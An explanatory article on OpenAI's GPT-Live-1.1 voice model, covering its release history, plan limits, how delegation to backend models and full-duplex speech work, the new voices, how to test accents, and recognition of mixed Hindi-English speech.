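# OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.1 voice model and its 13 new voices

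## What OpenAI released in October 2026

GPT-Live-1.1 is the AI model that people talk to when they use ChatGPT by voice. OpenAI released it on 15 October 2026, along with a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, and 13 new voices. On 19 November, OpenAI opened the model to outside developers, who can build it into their own apps and customer service lines.

The October release updated the ChatGPT voice feature that OpenAI had rebuilt in July. The July rebuild let users talk over the model and keep chatting while it looks something up. The October update improved accents, added voices for languages other than English, and made the model's small talk during searches more varied. Someone who last spoke to ChatGPT in the spring will probably notice the July changes far more than the October ones.

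### What the terms mean

A voice model takes in speech and answers in speech. The original ChatGPT voice feature instead used three models in sequence, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the launch post for the July models. One model transcribed what the user said, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model turned the reply into speech. Answers came slowly, and information could get lost between models. This arrangement is still available in ChatGPT's settings under the name Standard.

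Advanced Voice Mode used one model for the whole job. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* dates its launch to the summer of 2024 and describes it as an impressive step up from Siri and Alexa, with limitations that became more noticeable over time. The main limitation was that it was turn-based, so it had to wait for the speaker to finish before it could answer. It treated silence as the end of a turn, so it could start talking when the speaker had only paused to think.

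All the GPT-Live models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. This lets the user interrupt an answer and lets the model say "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

In delegation, the voice model hands a search, a hard question or an action to another model or agent, called the backend model, while it keeps up the conversation. The backend model was GPT-5.5 at the July launch. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as options on 9 September, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. GPT-Live-1 relies on delegation for recent information because its built-in knowledge stops at 31 July 2025, according to *GPT-Live 1*, OpenAI's developer page for the model. The preamble is what the voice model says while it waits, such as "checking...".

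A preset voice is a fixed synthetic voice that the user or developer picks from a list. ChatGPT offers only preset voices, and OpenAI has added safeguards meant to keep the model from imitating a real person. An API (application programming interface) lets developers use the model in their own software. For example, a shop that wants GPT-Live to answer questions about orders would use the API instead of the ChatGPT app.

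### From Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI launched GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, for phones and the web. The larger model became the default for subscribers to the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans, and mini became the default for free users. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that the company saw the launch as a step towards a future where people use AI mainly by voice.

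The new models could not handle live video or screen sharing, so users who needed either had to stay on Advanced Voice Mode. Developers had to wait for access to them. OpenAI also warned that the model might have a non-native accent or lack fluency in certain languages, a weakness the October release was meant to reduce.

On September 9, OpenAI changed the limits on voice use and moved Go subscribers from GPT-Live-1 down to mini. The next day it released GPT-Live-1 in the API. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI promised developers more control over how a voice agent speaks and acts. The model costs five cents a minute, plus the cost of the backend model, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. On September 23, OpenAI let the voice feature use plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps such as a calendar or an email account.

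OpenAI then released GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip in ChatGPT on 15 October. Developers did not get the new model that day, but on 16 October they got nine more voices for GPT-Live-1 and a tool that creates a custom voice from a written description. The two sets of voices are easy to confuse because they came out a day apart and share some languages. Their names differ, though, and the October API list does not include the voices heard in ChatGPT.

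GPT-Live-1.1 reached the API on 19 November at an unchanged price per minute, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, dates the announcement to 20 November because it uses Beijing time. Phoenix published the article at 6.40 a.m., when it was still the 19th in the United States. Both articles mention only GPT-Live-1.1, so developers can't assume from them that Quip is available too.

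GPT-Live-1.1 appears to be the newest model in the family. 自由時報 still called it the new generation on 25 November, and OpenAI's notes through mid-November list no successor.

On 10 November, in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, OpenAI announced that it would retire the older systems, Advanced and Standard, on 11 December 2026. Live video and screen sharing will continue to use Advanced until GPT-Live supports them.

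### What the October announcement promised

The official text is short. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the release a few sentences under 15 October, with three changes in them.

New voices take up the most space in OpenAI's October note, which lists French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, plus an English voice named Bubbie. The total of 13 comes from OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, which shows two voices for each of the six languages, plus Bubbie. The new voices join nine older ones that OpenAI remastered for GPT-Live in July. The help page also lists two Brazilian voices that the October note leaves out, so a user may count 15 additional voices in the app, or fewer, since the selection varies by region and account.

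In the note, OpenAI also promises "more natural accents across languages", but it does not list the languages or give any measure of the improvement. In July, it reported that people preferred the new models to Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, and it cited gains on tests of scientific reasoning, web search and telephone support. The October note includes no comparable results, so for now the claim about accents rests only on OpenAI's own description.

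OpenAI wrote in the note that the model now uses "a wider range of short phrases" to signal a search, so users should hear the same stock phrase, such as "checking...", less often. This doesn't mean the model will talk less while it waits, and users who dislike any preamble may notice little change from the October release.

OpenAI claimed more improvements when it opened the API. 自由時報 reported that GPT-Live-1.1 has better pronunciation than GPT-Live-1, recognizes speech more accurately, handles letters and digits better, and keeps its voice and accent more consistent when the conversation switches languages. 凤凰网 also reported that the model follows instructions more closely. ChatGPT subscribers have presumably had these improvements since October, because both outlets describe the API model as the one already in service for Plus and Pro, but the October note mentions only the accents.

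### Which plan gets which model

Users on the Free and Go plans talk to Quip, while those on the Plus, Pro and business plans get GPT-Live-1.1. The limits below come from the help page at the end of October. They apply to voice in ordinary chats over a rolling 24 hours.

| Plan | Model | Voice time in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | Limited; no published figure |
| Go | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | 3 hours |
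| Plus | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | Unlimited, subject to guardrails against abuse |
| Business Standard | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours, then 1.25 credits a minute |
| Business Premium | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours, then 1.25 credits a minute |
| K-12 Teachers | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |

Most large organisations pay 1.25 credits or five cents a minute from the start, depending on their contract, but some older Enterprise and Edu plans keep a three-hour allowance.

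Go and Plus subscribers get the same three hours of voice, so the only voice advantage of the more expensive Plus plan is the larger model. It is hard to say how much larger or better that model is, because OpenAI describes Quip only as a mini version of GPT-Live-1.1 and the note does not compare the two. Go subscribers have also had a less stable year than anyone else, with GPT-Live-1 in July, mini from September and Quip from October. If they feel that the voice got worse over the autumn, the September switch is a more likely cause than the October release.

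In September, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to the mini model when they used up their allowance. The same update removed the separate Instant, Medium and High settings for voice. Users now choose the backend model and its reasoning effort with the same controls as in text chat.

A reviewer who tries the release on a free account and writes about "GPT-Live-1.1" has probably been talking to Quip. The settings menu may also offer Live, Advanced and Standard side by side until the December retirement, but only Live uses the new models. Testers can check under Settings, then Voice, that Live is the active option before drawing conclusions.

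### Codex and dots

Two other OpenAI products, Codex and dots, come up alongside the voice models. Codex is the company's coding agent, which writes and changes software over many steps with little supervision. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September. The user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do alone. The dot, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, then works between conversations on its own cloud computer and brings results back for review. At launch OpenAI offered dots only to adults on certain Pro and business plans, and excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

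With agents like these, the voice model can delegate larger tasks than a web search. When OpenAI brought GPT-Live-1 to the API, it said the model was already delegating reasoning and actions in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's workspace for documents and longer tasks. In the ChatGPT desktop app, a user can start tasks by voice, check their progress and coordinate several agents in one conversation. If the user hangs up before a task requested by voice in Work is done, it can continue in text.

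Voice in Work on the web and phones draws on the voice allowance in the table, but the tasks also count towards the user's Work usage. Voice in the desktop app has separate prices and limits. The entry for 15 October lists GPT-Live-1.1 in ChatGPT Voice and does not mention Codex or dots.

### How many people use it

In July 2026 OpenAI said that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That figure covers "features like Voice and Dictation", and Dictation turns a recording into text that the user can edit and send. The number of people holding spoken conversations was therefore smaller, but OpenAI did not say by how much. The figure also dates from the day GPT-Live came out, so it measures the audience for the older systems.

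On 10 November OpenAI wrote that voice use had almost doubled since July and that nearly everyone using voice in ChatGPT was now on GPT-Live. It did not specify whether "use" meant people, conversations or minutes. Doubling the July figure to get 300 million weekly users would probably be a bad guess, since people who like the new models may be talking for longer.

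## What happens between a spoken question and the answer

Suppose someone opens ChatGPT's voice feature and asks, "Is my train late?" The voice model has no live timetable. It has to find out which train the person means, get another model to look it up, keep the conversation going in the meantime and then report the result. The person may change the question halfway through.

OpenAI describes this process in most detail in its developer guides, which cover GPT-Live-1. GPT-Live-1.1 probably works much the same way in ChatGPT, except that OpenAI's software does some jobs that a developer's software would do elsewhere.

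### One question, step by step

The phone sends audio to the model continuously, even while the model is talking, rather than submitting a finished question. OpenAI explained in July that the model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

Developers write a prompt that specifies when the model should delegate. The template in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* has the model ask a short question first if the user's request is unclear. "Is my train late?" is too vague to look up, so the model asks which train. The person answers, "The 8.14 to, um..." and stops to think.

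The right response here is silence or a murmured "mhmm". Engineers call these listening sounds backchannels, and developers can ask for more or fewer of them. One OpenAI sample prompt asks a fitness coach for roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute, while another has a fractions tutor listen mostly in silence. The model also has to interpret these sounds when the user makes them, since an "mm-hmm" during an answer usually means "go on".

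Once the person adds "Leeds", the voice model can delegate the search by generating a special marker that requests work from the backend model. The two models share the context of the conversation, but OpenAI runs them separately, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. While the backend model searches, the voice model might say "Let me look that up", but OpenAI's template forbids it to guess the result. This matters for trains because confidently giving someone the wrong time is worse than making them wait.

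Then the person cuts in to say, "Sorry, I meant the 8.40." Both the speech and the search now have to change, and stopping one does not stop the other.

When a user interrupts, the model should stop talking, but it may carry on for a moment. OpenAI warns developers that instructions can encourage the model to yield but don't give precise control over when it does. LiveKit, whose software connects apps to voice models, says in its documentation that an app has no command for cutting off a GPT-Live response. The app can stop playing the audio, but the model keeps generating speech until it stops on its own.

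The search for the 8.14 also continues, because interrupting the conversation doesn't stop backend work, according to OpenAI's delegation guide. The correction has to trigger a new request, and software has to discard the old result, or the person may hear about the wrong train. Developers are responsible for that software in their own apps, and OpenAI is responsible for it in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users can't see how reliably it works, so it's worth listening for "8.40" in the answer.

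A stale train time is only a nuisance, but the same separation could cost money if the person had asked the model to book a seat. A model that goes quiet when told to stop talking has not necessarily cancelled the booking.

When the result arrives, the voice model paraphrases it, as OpenAI has trained it to do with text the backend sends to be spoken. It might say that the 8.40 is running six minutes late and leave out the rest of what the search found. Another interruption, or one of the safety checks that run during the call, can still cut this sentence short, so the person may not hear the answer even though the backend has finished its work. Asking again should be quick, because OpenAI's template has the model repeat a result it already has instead of starting a new search.

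A wrong time zone setting can also cause errors in answers about travel. ChatGPT's voice feature uses the time zone of the phone or browser to interpret words like "today" and "tomorrow", so a traveller whose phone is still set to the previous time zone could get the timetable for the wrong day. If an answer seems off, OpenAI advises users to check that setting or give the exact date, time zone or location.

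### What older designs did with the same question

The original ChatGPT voice feature would have passed the train question through its chain of three models. The second, a text model, received only a transcript, so it could not tell a hesitant "Leeds" from a confident one unless the transcript showed the difference.

Interruptions were also awkward. If someone spoke during the answer, the software around the models had to stop the speech synthesiser, work out how the new words changed the old request and start the chain again. OpenAI says developers often had to coordinate this themselves. One strength of chains is that the model in the middle can be any text model, including the best one available. People first talked to OpenAI's frontier models this way.

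Advanced Voice Mode was a single speech model, although some descriptions treat it as a chain too. It ran on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company trained that model so that the same neural network processes every input and output, whether text, images or sound. OpenAI gave the same description when it replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July.

GPT-4o also responded to audio quickly, in 320 milliseconds on average and as little as 232, which OpenAI compared to human response times in conversation. So treating silence as the end of a turn was a bigger problem for Advanced Voice Mode than slow replies. Someone who paused after "the 8.14 to, um..." could get an answer before saying "Leeds". Background noise could also trigger a response.

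If the system waits longer before replying, it interrupts less but feels sluggish, and if it waits less, it cuts more people off. A faster model would not have fixed this. GPT-Live doesn't need to pick one waiting time because it can use everything it has heard so far to decide whether "to, um..." sounds finished, though it can still decide wrongly.

There is some evidence that GPT-Live-1 is less likely to misjudge when a speaker has finished. The language-learning company Speak found that the model cut its tutor's interruptions of learners by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a customer's early evaluation that OpenAI chose to publish in its launch post. Still, language learners pause a lot, so a system that relies on a silence timer would be especially likely to interrupt them.

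Another problem with Advanced Voice Mode was that the same model handled both speech and reasoning, so OpenAI could not plug in a better text model as it could with a chain. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who had early access to GPT-Live, wrote on his blog that the old voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era. He had mostly stopped using it because the model was too old and weak to help much with brainstorming. With delegation, OpenAI can again upgrade the backend without retraining the voice.

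### How one model can listen and talk at once

OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's architecture, and The Batch noted that it gave no parameter counts or latency measurements at launch. The principle is easier to see in Moshi, a model that the French research lab Kyutai released in 2024 with a full technical paper. Its developers described it as the "first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model".

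Moshi cuts sound into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 a second. For every frame, it takes in the user's newest audio and predicts the next frame of its own. It keeps the two streams separate, so it can distinguish its own voice from the user's even when they overlap.

Moshi can predict silence as well as speech, so it needs no separate component to decide whose turn it is. While the user is speaking, the most likely next slice of Moshi's own audio is usually silence, and occasionally the start of an "mhmm". When the user talks over an answer, the user's audio makes silence more likely, and Moshi trails off. Moshi also predicts the text of its words slightly ahead of the sound, which helps it speak in sensible sentences.

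Kyutai puts Moshi's theoretical delay at 160 milliseconds, the length of two frames, and its delay in practice at about 200 milliseconds. In January 2026, Nvidia released PersonaPlex, a model with openly available weights that builds on Moshi.

OpenAI's design may differ from this. OpenAI has not said that GPT-Live works in frames at all, and "many times per second" would fit many frame lengths besides 80 milliseconds. Moshi's 200 milliseconds therefore can't be used to estimate how fast ChatGPT replies, especially over a mobile connection.

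Delegation also has precedents. Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, had already paired a model that handles the conversation with one that reasons in the background. The Batch credits OpenAI with combining the two ideas at the scale of ChatGPT.

Listening while speaking makes new things possible, such as live translation, where the model can start translating a sentence before the speaker finishes it. OpenAI's sample interpreter prompt bans all delegation, so the voice model translates alone. The prompt also needs strict rules to keep the model from answering the questions it is supposed to translate.

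The same ability creates mistakes that a turn-based model could not make. During the preview, Willison found that GPT-Live kept interrupting him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, apparently including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He found this rude and condescending and reported it, and as far as he could tell, OpenAI made some changes that reduced it. OpenAI's guide now offers developers a sample prompt that makes the model burst out laughing over a friend's funny story, so the bug was that the model laughed at the wrong times.

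### Why the model keeps saying "checking..."

A search takes longer than most people will wait in silence on a call. The silence could mean that the model is working, that it didn't hear the question or that the connection has dropped, whereas in a text chat the user can see that something is happening. Preambles fill the silence. OpenAI recommended them for GPT-Realtime-2, an earlier voice model for developers, to avoid "awkward silence".

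One "checking..." before a train time is harmless, but the preamble becomes irritating when the model delegates often, as it can during voice coding. A programmer may ask where a setting is, then what its value is, then which files use it, and each question can trigger a search. The programmer is usually reading or thinking during these waits, so the preamble interrupts them without telling them anything new, and hearing the same word every time makes the interruption more irritating.

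*Prompting GPT-Live*, OpenAI's advice to developers, contains sample prompts for a quiet and a chatty version of a coding assistant that looks things up. The quiet version says "Okay, looking it up", then stays silent until it has the answer, which it gives in one short sentence. The chatty version describes what it is checking and passes on new information as it arrives, but its prompt forbids it to repeat the status, pad the wait or thank the user for waiting.

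The phrases in GPT-Live-1.1 are more varied, so they sound less repetitive, but they still interrupt. A programmer who wants quiet may benefit more from a lower reasoning effort, which leaves less time to fill.

Developers have more control than ChatGPT users. If their own software runs the backend, they can cancel the automatic acknowledgment that follows a delegation before the model generates it, though the model may still speak unprompted. ChatGPT users can ask the model to stay quiet and listen, and OpenAI says that it will. Users will have to test whether this also suppresses preambles during a search.

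OpenAI warns developers that a preamble such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any backend work has started. The voice model produces the spoken words and the backend request separately, so it can produce the words without the request. If ChatGPT says it is checking the 8.40 but no answer follows, asking again makes more sense than waiting.

### Which model does the thinking

At the July launch, users chose between three levels of reasoning for voice. Instant used GPT-5.5 Instant in the background, while Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking at the matching effort level. The smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, could only call GPT-5.5 Instant.

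Voice and text chat have shared controls since September, so the "High" option mentioned in a July review isn't in the voice settings.

The backend GPT-Live-1.1 uses today is less clear, because OpenAI named none in its October announcement. On 7 October, OpenAI had made GPT-6 Sol the chat model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and announced GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go. MacRumors (2026) then reported on 23 November that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was rolling out to the same four paid plans. If voice follows the text chat, a Plus subscriber's spoken question in early December probably goes to GPT-6.2 Sol, and a free user's goes to GPT-6 Luna. This is an inference from how the controls work, and OpenAI may route some voice requests differently.

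More reasoning effort mostly helps with questions that the voice model hands to the backend. It should not improve the timing of an "mhmm" or make the accent more natural, because the voice model handles those itself. For "Is my train late?", extra effort would mostly lengthen the wait. It could be worthwhile when a passenger asks whether a delay entitles them to a refund, because the backend must find and apply the rail company's rules.

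OpenAI similarly suggests that developers start with GPT-6 Luna as the backend and try GPT-6 Sol for more complex tasks, which implies that many spoken requests don't need the strongest model.

### What the voice model cannot do by itself

The voice model is less capable than its backend. OpenAI says in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report on the July models, that both were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. According to The Batch, the biggest gains over Advanced Voice Mode came on tasks that GPT-Live passed to its backend. When a user hears a clever answer, the backend has often worked it out and the voice model has put it into words.

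The voice model also can't process images or video. OpenAI lists only text and audio as inputs for GPT-Live-1. ChatGPT users can still add a photo to a voice conversation. In the developer version, the photo goes to a backend model that can read images and sends back a text description. ChatGPT presumably does something similar. The voice model then has only the information in that description. If the description of a station departure board includes a train's delay but not its platform, the backend has to process the photo again to answer a question about the platform. Users still need Advanced Voice Mode to share live video.

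The voice model also cannot run code. In the July system card, OpenAI said that the GPT-Live models could not execute code and had no broad access to tools apart from the models they delegate to. When a user asks by voice for a calculation in Python or a change to a program, the backend does the work and the voice model reports on it. OpenAI said it would reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools, so this limit is partly a safety decision and could change in a later version.

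## Choosing a voice and judging its accent

The ChatGPT app has up to 24 voices. Nine are older than GPT-Live, and the other 15 work only with it. Most of the newer voices belong to a particular language. OpenAI's launch announcements contain no accent scores, so users have to judge by ear whether a German or Hindi voice sounds like a native speaker.

### The 13 voices

The ChatGPT names below come from the help page that OpenAI updated in early December. The developer names come from OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, a guide to GPT-Live-1.

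| Language | New in ChatGPT in October | Developer voices for GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| French | Aube, Rivage | Brise, Sillage |
| German | Sonna, Miko | Nuri, Juni, Flitz |
| Hindi | Leher, Neer | Nira |
| Japanese | Himari, Rindō | Harema, Shida |
| Korean | Haetsal, Hanul | Noeul |
| Mexican Spanish | Tinta, Arrullo | None listed |
| English | Bubbie | Ten, with accents from Australian to Filipino |

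The table lists 13 new voices in seven languages, including Bubbie, whose English is the seventh. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) is less clear because it mentions 13 new voices in seven languages "along with" Bubbie, which could mean 14.

That count excludes the two Brazilian voices, Viola and Rio. They were on the help page by 30 October, but OpenAI did not announce them in its release notes between July and October, so it is unclear when OpenAI added them.

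OpenAI's *Text to speech*, a guide for developers who want text read aloud, also lists 13 built-in voices, but these are a different set from GPT-Live-1.1's 13 new voices.

Bubbie is the only new voice with a described character. According to Business Standard, grandmothers inspired it, and the name resembles a Yiddish word for grandmother. For the other 12, the help page gives only a name and a language, so users have to listen to a voice such as Rivage to find out what it sounds like. OpenAI tells developers whether the voices available to them sound masculine or feminine, but the help page omits this for the 12.

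### Picking and changing a voice

People using voice for the first time on a phone choose a voice before the conversation starts. To change it later, they open Settings, then Voice, and select Voice again. If they change it during a conversation, ChatGPT starts a new call in the same chat.

The older voices are in the same menu. Going by OpenAI's short descriptions of each voice's temperament, Spruce, Cove and Arbor are calmer, while Breeze, Juniper and Maple are livelier. Ember should come across as self-assured, Vale as curious and Sol as laid-back.

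Sol shares its name with the text model GPT-6 Sol, but choosing the voice does not choose the model.

These nine voices date from the time of Advanced Voice Mode. Tom's Guide's *I just tried ChatGPT’s 5 new voices* found all nine in the app after an earlier expansion, working in both voice modes available then. Since the July remastering, Cove may sound different from the Cove a user chose a year ago.

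Anyone who sees none of the new voices should first check that Live is the selected mode.

The ready-made ChatGPT personalities don't apply to Live. Users can still ask for a different tone or a slower pace during a conversation, though there is no exact speed control.

### Language, accent and voice

If someone selects Cove and asks for a soup recipe in Portuguese, the language of the answer is Portuguese. The accent is how the model pronounces it, which could suggest a speaker from Lisbon, one from São Paulo, or an American who learned Portuguese as a second language. The voice is the set of qualities, such as pitch and timbre, that make the speaker recognisable as Cove.

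ChatGPT has settings for voice and language, but not for accent. The Language setting tells the model which language the user speaks most often, and is meant for people whose speech ChatGPT has mistaken for another language. To hear a different language, the user can ask for it. The user can also ask for a particular accent, such as a Lisbon accent, but OpenAI doesn't promise that this will work.

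A post on OpenAI's community forum, *European Portuguese Voice Option in Calls*, shows why the distinction matters. The writer, whose ancestors came from Portugal, was trying to learn the Portuguese spoken there and complained that ChatGPT only had Brazilian pronunciation. A Brazilian might have found nothing wrong with the accent, but this learner wanted one native to Portugal.

Viola and Rio would not help this learner, and Tinta and Arrullo may not suit someone preparing to move to Madrid. OpenAI doesn't name a region for its French and German voices, so someone in Montreal or Vienna would need to listen to them to judge whether they sound local.

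OpenAI's developer tools also treat voice and accent as partly separate. Developers with permission can make a custom voice from a recording, but for a British accent, OpenAI tells them to request British English in the instructions as well. The recording alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to determine the model's pronunciation, even in English. On GPT-Live-1, custom voices support only English accents.

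### Why a voice can sound foreign

A speech model learns a voice from examples. If all the examples are in English, the model has no examples of that speaker's Hindi. It has to combine the speaker's timbre with Hindi sounds learned from other people, and some English pronunciation habits may carry over into the Hindi.

Individual sounds are one source of accent problems. The Hindi words *dāl* ("lentils") and *ḍāl* ("branch") differ only in their first consonant. The tongue touches the teeth for the first and curls back for the second. The English *d* is between the two, so a voice that uses it will sound foreign in both words and may make them hard to tell apart.

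Rhythm is another. English speakers shorten or swallow unstressed vowels, so "chocolate" often has two syllables in English, while the Spanish word has four, all clearly pronounced. A voice can get every Spanish sound roughly right and still have an English rhythm.

The recordings don't separate the person from the accent. If a speaker is recorded only in English, the data doesn't show which features belong to the speaker and which to English. Recordings of a bilingual speaker can help, because the person stays the same while the language changes. Recordings of many speakers in each language also help, because they contain the same sounds in different voices.

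Building a voice from a native speaker's recordings avoids much of this, at least in that speaker's own language. OpenAI labels all its non-English developer voices "natural" rather than "generated", which presumably means a real person recorded them. Its ChatGPT help page has no such label, so it is unclear whether Hindi speakers recorded Leher and Neer. If they did, Leher may speak English with an Indian accent, though plenty of users in India would prefer that.

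### What should happen when the language changes

A user talking to Leher in Hindi might ask for the next sentence in English. Leher will sound like the same person if it keeps an Indian accent, but it may sound like someone else if it switches to an American one. Bilingual people differ in whether their accent changes between languages, so there isn't one right answer for the model to learn.

Single words are even harder to judge. Hindi speakers use many English words, such as "meeting", and usually pronounce them in an Indian way. An American pronunciation of "meeting" would sound wrong in the middle of a Hindi sentence, even though it is correct English.

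The way a model generates speech may add to the problem. Moshi, the French research model, predicts each slice of sound from the audio before it. This helps keep the voice steady, but it can also carry the old accent into the new language. OpenAI has not said whether this also happens with GPT-Live.

When GPT-Live-1.1 reached developers in November, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that the model keeps its voice and accent more consistent across languages. That could mean that Leher keeps the same accent in every language or that it reliably uses a suitable accent for each, and a user could like one behavior but be annoyed by the other.

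Voices can also drift within a single language. Holguin reported in *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode adds natural speech and live voice translation* that the older system had occasional lapses in tone or pitch, some of which depended on the chosen voice. The report predates GPT-Live, but it is a good reason to test the voice one plans to use rather than rely on a review of another.

### What OpenAI has measured

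In July, OpenAI said that it had optimised GPT-Live for "some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT", without naming them. It also warned of non-native accents and gaps in fluency. These are different faults, since a model with a perfect accent can still choose the wrong word.

In OpenAI's July listening comparisons, participants compared whole conversations for overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and how natural the interaction felt, so the results don't settle either point. Someone could prefer GPT-Live because it interrupts less, even if its German sounds American. The tests OpenAI added in September covered customer-service tasks, pauses and reply speed, and also had no accent score.

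There is even less evidence about the accents of the October voices. Business Standard wrote that OpenAI wants them to sound more local and natural, but that only describes the aim. Neither the release note nor the help page includes ratings by native listeners for GPT-Live-1.1 or Quip. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for GPT-Live-1.1, but system cards report on safety, so it probably doesn't include accent ratings.

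### How to test an accent

Chatting with each voice for five minutes and picking a favourite is fine for personal use. A teacher in Paris who is choosing between Aube and Cove for pupils to practise French with needs a fairer test, which takes an afternoon, because a favourite picked from short chats would partly reflect which voice was more pleasant or gave better answers.

Both voices should read the same sentences, including names, numbers and dates, where mistakes are common and easy to hear. For example, they could read a sentence about Guillaume arriving in Reims on 1 March with a 97-euro ticket. French speakers pronounce Reims roughly like "rance". They say "premier" for the first of the month but use ordinary numbers for the other days. In France, 97 is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", while many Swiss and Belgian speakers say "nonante-sept". The teacher should note a wrong date or the use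 of "nonante-sept" separately from the accent, because the first is a reading error and the second is a regional choice.

To record the voices, the teacher can type each sentence into a Live conversation and ask ChatGPT to read it word for word. GPT-Live may paraphrase, so the teacher should discard any recording with different words. The teacher should also start a new chat for each voice, stay on the same plan so that the model doesn't change, and make several recordings, because one good take may be luck. Reading aloud is easier than conversation, so it makes sense to follow OpenAI's advice for custom voices and compare them on the same short passage plus a few conversational turns.

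**The listeners should be native speakers from the region that matters, in this case France.** Fluent learners often miss small errors, and the teacher already knows which voice is which. Adding recordings of a real Parisian and a fluent foreigner shows whether the listeners can hear the difference.

In a blind paired test, listeners hear the same sentence in both voices, in random order and without names. Asking "Which speaker sounds more as if they grew up in France?" is better than asking "Which do you prefer?", which invites them to judge the timbre. Liking one voice more may still influence their answers, because the test can't hide the difference between Aube and Cove.

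If 20 listeners each judge one pair and all of them guess, Aube will get 13 or more votes about 13% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time. So 13 votes is weak evidence and 15 is fairly good. Playing 20 sentences to one friend doesn't replace 20 listeners, because that friend's taste affects every answer.

Testing whether accents have improved is harder, because Aube has no earlier version. Testers can record an older voice such as Cove in both Advanced and Live, but only until Advanced closes on 11 December. Any difference between those recordings would reflect all the changes since Advanced Voice Mode, including the July remastering. To isolate the October update, a tester would need recordings of GPT-Live-1 from before 15 October. ChatGPT's audio clips won't help, because OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days. Developers who still have access to GPT-Live-1 can instead compare it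 directly with GPT-Live-1.1, using a voice that both models offer.

**A score helps if the size of the difference matters.** In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners rate each recording from 1 to 5, and the tester averages the ratings. For an accent test, 1 could mean "clearly foreign" and 5 "clearly local". Ordinary MOS tests often measure naturalness or quality instead, so a smooth, human-sounding voice with the wrong accent can score well.

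Small differences in mean opinion score are easy to overrate. If 20 people's ratings typically vary by about 0.9 points around the average, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 points either way, so scores of 4.2 for Aube and 4.0 for Rivage would not show that Aube is better. Scores from separate tests are also hard to compare, because people rate a voice more generously after hearing a bad one.

An average can also hide a disagreement. If ten listeners from Mexico give Tinta a 5 and ten from Spain give it a 3, the average is 4, which describes neither group. The tester should report each group's average separately.

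For anyone who plans to switch languages, it helps to play listeners the end of a Hindi answer followed by the start of an English one, then ask whether both sound like the same person and whether the English accent is the one they would want. A voice may sound like the same person in both languages but have an English accent that listeners don't want.

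## Using Hindi and mixed Hindi-English speech, and India's part in the release

People can talk to ChatGPT in Hindi, English or the mixture of the two that many Indians use every day. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1.1 is better at understanding this mixture, but its launch announcements include no recognition scores for Hindi. Tests of other speech systems suggest which mistakes are likely, and users can check for them in about half an hour.

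### Why mixed speech is hard to recognise

"Mujhe kal ki meeting cancel karni hai" means "I have to cancel tomorrow's meeting". Five of its words are Hindi and two are English. Linguists call this code-switching, which means mixing two languages in one conversation or sentence.

The two English words contain most of the request's meaning. Software can probably still work out the meaning if it misses "ki", but not if it misses "cancel". In *CoSE-E*, a test of mixed speech at work, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that speakers often switch into English for technical terms such as "VPN" and "payroll cycle". Recognition errors therefore tend to fall on the most important words.

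"Meeting" also follows Hindi grammar here. It is feminine, so the speaker says "ki" and "karni" instead of "ka" and "karna". Some people would call it a Hindi word borrowed from English, and others an English word in a Hindi sentence. Gupta and colleagues treat both cases alike, because either way the software has to recognise an English word inside another language.

Mixed Hindi-English speech can also be written in more than one script. Hindi uses Devanagari and English uses Latin letters, but Indians write the English word "meeting" as either "meeting" or मीटिंग, and many type whole Hindi sentences in Latin letters on their phones. A speech recogniser trained on this material learns several correct spellings for the same spoken word.

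Developers also have little mixed speech to train on. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a research review, lists 15 papers on Hindi-English but only one each on Tamil-English and Urdu-English. The number of papers is a rough guide to how many recordings exist, but a developer working on Tamil-English probably has far fewer than one working on Hindi-English.

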